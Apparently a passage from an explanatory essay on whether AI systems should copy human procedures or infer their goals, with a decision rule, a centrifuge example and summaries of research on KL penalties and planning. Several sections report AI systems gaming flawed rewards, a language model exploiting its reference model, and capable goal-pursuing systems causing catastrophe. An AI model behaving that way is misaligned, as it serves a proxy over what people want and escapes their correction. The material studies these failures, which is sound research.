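Suppose V = 1, M = 0, λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, so the system infers the right goal 95% of the time. If pursuing a wrong goal loses 9, copying is better when the chance of a relevant change is below 0.55. If it loses only 1, that threshold falls to 0.15. The next table varies both kinds of loss.

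| Loss from an outdated procedure (M) | Copy until Δ exceeds, if L = 1 | If L = 9 | If L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 55% | copying always wins |
| 1 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 11% | 21% |

If following an old procedure after the environment changes would do serious harm, even a small chance of change can justify trying to infer the procedure's goal, so copying isn't always the cautious choice.

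Like the original rule, this one covers changes in the means to a goal but not in the goal itself. It also assumes that copying the procedure and inferring its goal are the only options. When both have a negative expected payoff, the system should do neither.

### A laboratory buys a new centrifuge

A hypothetical laboratory prepares blood samples for a test of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The technicians spin each sample at 1,200 revolutions per minute for ten minutes, then draw off the plasma, the liquid on top. A gentle spin brings down the heavier blood cells but leaves many platelets in the plasma, while a hard spin brings down the platelets too.

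The laboratory then replaces its centrifuge with one that holds samples 18 cm from the centre instead of 12.5 cm. At a given speed, the force is proportional to that distance, so 1,200 revolutions per minute now produces about 290 times the force of gravity instead of 200. An AI system that copies the old setting will spin the samples 44% too hard.

A system that infers the purpose might do worse. It has seen technicians separate cells from plasma and may conclude that they want the plasma as clear as possible. The new centrifuge can achieve that by spinning much harder, which removes the platelets. The sample then looks excellent, but the test gives a false result.

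The rule works better when applied to each step separately than to the whole procedure. The values here are again V = 1, M = 0, λ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and L = 9. The new centrifuge has almost nothing to do with how technicians label the tubes, so Δ for that step may be 1%, and the system should copy it. If there is a 90% chance that the old spin setting no longer works, copying it has an expected payoff of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for inferring what the plasma is for.

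It can do better still by inferring a more modest goal, which is to give the samples the same force as before. The force depends on the square of the speed, so the new setting is

1,200 × √(12.5/18) = 1,000 revolutions per minute.

This keeps whatever the old force achieved, including benefits the system doesn't know about. If the modest goal has only a 1% chance of being wrong, its expected payoff is 0.85. The system has to understand how the setting works, but not the test. In the maize example, "heat the grain in something alkaline" has the same advantage over "soften the grain somehow".

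The laboratory can also test the new setting by counting platelets in a few spare samples. Suppose the test subtracts 0.02 from the payoff and catches nine out of ten wrong goals before a doctor relies on the results, so that in those cases the laboratory loses only the value of the sample. The payoff from inferring the broader purpose then rises from 0.45 to about 0.84.

A change in the law can be harder to handle than a change of equipment. Suppose a bookkeeper has always reported payments above €1,000 to the tax office because the law required it, and a new law lowers the limit to €500. An AI system that copies her procedure will now break the law. Inferring her goal is also difficult, because "report what the law requires" and "report large payments" both fit everything she has done. More of her old reports wouldn't show which goal is hers, since she prepared them all under the same law.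 Reports from a country with a different limit would help, as would asking her or reading the new law.

### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

In the evolutionary models, payoff means reproductive success, or whatever else makes a learning strategy spread. AI systems spread because developers build them and customers use them, which doesn't guarantee that they serve what people value. The rule above still applies, because people can set V, M and L according to their own values. The equilibrium results can't simply carry over, because they predict only which strategies will spread. If a model predicts that action copiers will take over in a stable world, people still have to decide whether they want that.

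Bad human procedures are also much more likely to be dropped in some fields than in others. People soon drop a recipe that makes bad dough, but an office may keep a useless form for decades because nobody checks whether it helps. Suppose only 80% of the procedures in some field ever worked, but the goals behind them are sound. With M = 0 and the other figures as before, copying has an expected payoff of at most 0.80. Inferring the goal has an expected payoff of 0.85 if a wrong goal loses 1, so it is better even in a world that never changes. If a wrong goal loses 9, copying remains better until Δ reaches about 0.44.

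This creates a problem for causally opaque procedures. When results are quick and visible, people have probably weeded out most bad procedures, but a learner could also rebuild the good ones with feedback at each step. When results are slow or hidden, a learner most needs the inherited procedure but has the least reason to assume that anyone has checked it. The lime in the maize recipe shows that a valuable step can survive under such conditions, but it doesn't show how many worthless or harmful steps have also survived.

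The size of the loss also differs. In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, pursuing the wrong outcome earns −β, the same as a wrong action. For an AI system, a wrong goal may do far more damage than a wrong action, because the system can keep finding new ways to pursue the goal.

Laboratories that use the same AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 laboratories has its own technician, and each technician has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a procedure, about 50 laboratories will get it wrong, and the others can notice that their results disagree. If all 1,000 use the same AI system, there is a 95% chance that none gets it wrong and a 5% chance that they all do, which leaves no correct laboratory for comparison. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when every laboratory fails at once, patients may have nowhere else to go.

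A shared AI system can repeat an outdated procedure everywhere just as easily as it can repeat a wrong inference about the goal, so shared errors are a problem in both cases. However, once somebody finds the error, developers can correct every copy with a single update.

Critical social learners do well in the models because they can test what they copy and survive a failure. An AI system can test a procedure in a laboratory that has a few samples to spare, but an operator can't safely risk blacking out a city to find out whether the system understands how to run its power grid. A simulation avoids that danger but may omit the change that made the old procedure unreliable. When tests are unsafe or unrealistic, the system has to act on its first estimates of Δ and ε, which may both be wrong.

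### Why greater ability may favour copying

More capable AI systems need less effort to infer goals, which lowers λ in the rule and is a reason for them to infer more often. But greater ability may not change ε. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, even a learner that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly can't determine what the person wants without further assumptions.

Greater ability may also raise L. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed goal, defined by outcomes, that only approximates what the designer wants. It contrasts such goals with objectives that judge actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people.

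Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which falls over and does little harm if its controller is untrained. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal may instead rearrange the world into something people would hate. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed goal of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. They also prove that limiting the system's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

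The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the system knows its environment, finds the best possible way to pursue its goal, and never revises the goal. A real system might ask for corrections or be unable to find the most extreme strategies. The general direction of the argument is therefore more useful here than its worst case.

With V = 1 and M = 0, a limited system with λ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and L = 1 should copy until Δ exceeds 15%. Suppose a more capable system infers goals without effort (λ = 0) but has the same error rate and can do nine times as much damage with a wrong goal (L = 9). It should copy until Δ exceeds 50%. To lower that threshold to 15%, it would have to reduce its error rate from 5% to 1.5%.

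A capable system might infer a procedure's goal correctly, for example because it knows more about people or recognises when two explanations fit equally well. It might also notice sooner that a procedure is out of date. But someone would have to measure these improvements, because a system's skill at achieving goals is poor evidence that it has inferred the right ones.

### Pursuing a goal while staying close to people

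A system can also combine the two methods. It pursues an inferred goal but pays a penalty for behaving differently from people. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely the system is to choose that action than people are, then averages these over the system's own choices. If w is the weight on the penalty, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to

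(probability that people choose it) × exp(inferred reward / w).

A very large w reproduces human behaviour, and w = 0 ignores it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. People's real ratings of them are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. The starting behaviour is to choose them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The next table is calculated from these figures with the penalty added.

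| Weight on staying close (w) | Chooses the best answer | Chooses the worst answer | Average real rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure copying | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate penalty works better than either pure method. The inferred reward helps the system choose between the two common answers, while the penalty makes it less likely to choose the rare bad one. But choosing w is difficult because the system's own score keeps rising as w falls, even after the real rating has started to drop.

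The penalty can also fail when the reward contains rare but very large errors. Suppose people take some action once in a million times. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the inferred reward overrates the action by 1,000, the same change adds 10 to the expected reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes this failure and shows that replacing KL with another measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence, can limit it when extreme errors are not too common.

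It also matters whether a system stays close to people's actions or to the situations they get into, because small differences in action can add up. A driver who turns the wheel slightly differently at each moment can end up on a different road. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that keeping a system close to the situations, rather than just the actions, can prevent this kind of exploitation and still improve real performance. Its tests covered four realistic environments and a simple grid.

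*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work on language models sometimes omits the penalty. One reason to omit it is that it also limits how far a system can improve on its starting behaviour.

### A drawer that stayed shut

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested a method that combines imitation with planning on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, starting from a policy that imitated ten scripted demonstrations. At each moment, a planner generated 256 variations on what that policy would do, scored them with a learned reward, and acted on an average weighted towards those with high scores. Searching harder meant giving the top scores more weight.

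The reward came from people's judgements of which of two short clips was better. One researcher judged 300 pairs without knowing which clip had the higher true score. When they had a preference, they chose the higher-scoring clip 97.6% of the time.

The imitating policy opened the drawer in all ten of its runs. The planner opened it in all 20 runs with the weakest search, but in none of 20 with stronger searches. The problem was the learned reward, because with a perfect reward the planner scored 1,090, compared with 898 for the imitating policy. The learned reward was good at comparing ordinary clips but not the clips the planner ranked highest.

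More judgements helped in some cases. With 2,000 computer-generated judgements, harder search raised the drawer score from 899 to 948, but still cut the score in a plate-sliding task from 977 to 319.

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how much search is justified when the reward is flawed. The guaranteed improvement is the improvement the reward predicts, minus the spread of the reward's errors times the distance the planner moves from its starting variations. If the planner puts all its weight on the best k of N variations, that distance is √(N/k − 1), which is about 16 for the single best of 256 and 1.7 for the best 64.

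If the scores follow a bell curve, the single best of 256 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so picking it is guaranteed to help only if the spread of the errors is less than about 18% of the spread of the scores. Averaging over the best quarter is guaranteed to help as long as that figure is below about 73%. These percentages follow from the formula but are not in the paper. A planner whose reward may be wrong should choose a broad group of good options over the single best one.

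The safest remedy tested was a cautious search based on this result, adjusted with 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. Even this way of pursuing the inferred goal did slightly worse than copying, keeping 86–94% of the imitating policy's score in the drawer and plate tasks. The rule above would predict this, since the environment hadn't changed and the copied policy already worked well. The experiment doesn't show which method would do better if the drawer were stiffer or in a different place.

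### When nobody has shown the system what to do

Environmental change is also a problem for the combined method. The system usually stays close to a learned model of people, and that model is least reliable in situations where it has no data on how they act. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system could exploit this unreliability.

In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor of human behavior gives some probability even to actions people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. A system that pursues a reward can choose whichever of those actions earns the most, and the penalty for doing so may be small.

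The argument is strongest for an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations. "Behave like a person until something new happens, then maximise the reward" is a fairly simple description. If it takes 100 more bits to write down than "behave like a person", the predictor gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Even this small weight limits the total penalty for switching to reward maximisation to about 100 bits over the system's whole life, while the gains from switching can keep growing. More demonstrations barely help, because some simple event will always be new.

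Real predictors are not ideal, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to show the full effect. But they trained a language model to pursue a reward while staying close to its original behaviour, and found that the trained model exploited the original model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic.

Their alternative is to stay close to a predictor that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. This avoids the problem in theory, but it takes far too much computation to use directly, and they had no practical version to test.

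Asking someone is a third option, besides the two in the rule. Suppose V = 1, M = 0, λ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and L = 9, and there is a 60% chance that the procedure is out of date. Copying has an expected payoff of 0.40, and inferring the goal has one of 0.45. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.2 and always gives the right answer, its expected payoff is 0.80.

But the person has to know the answer. The technician knows that the test needs platelets, whereas the maize cook doesn't know that the lime prevents pellagra.
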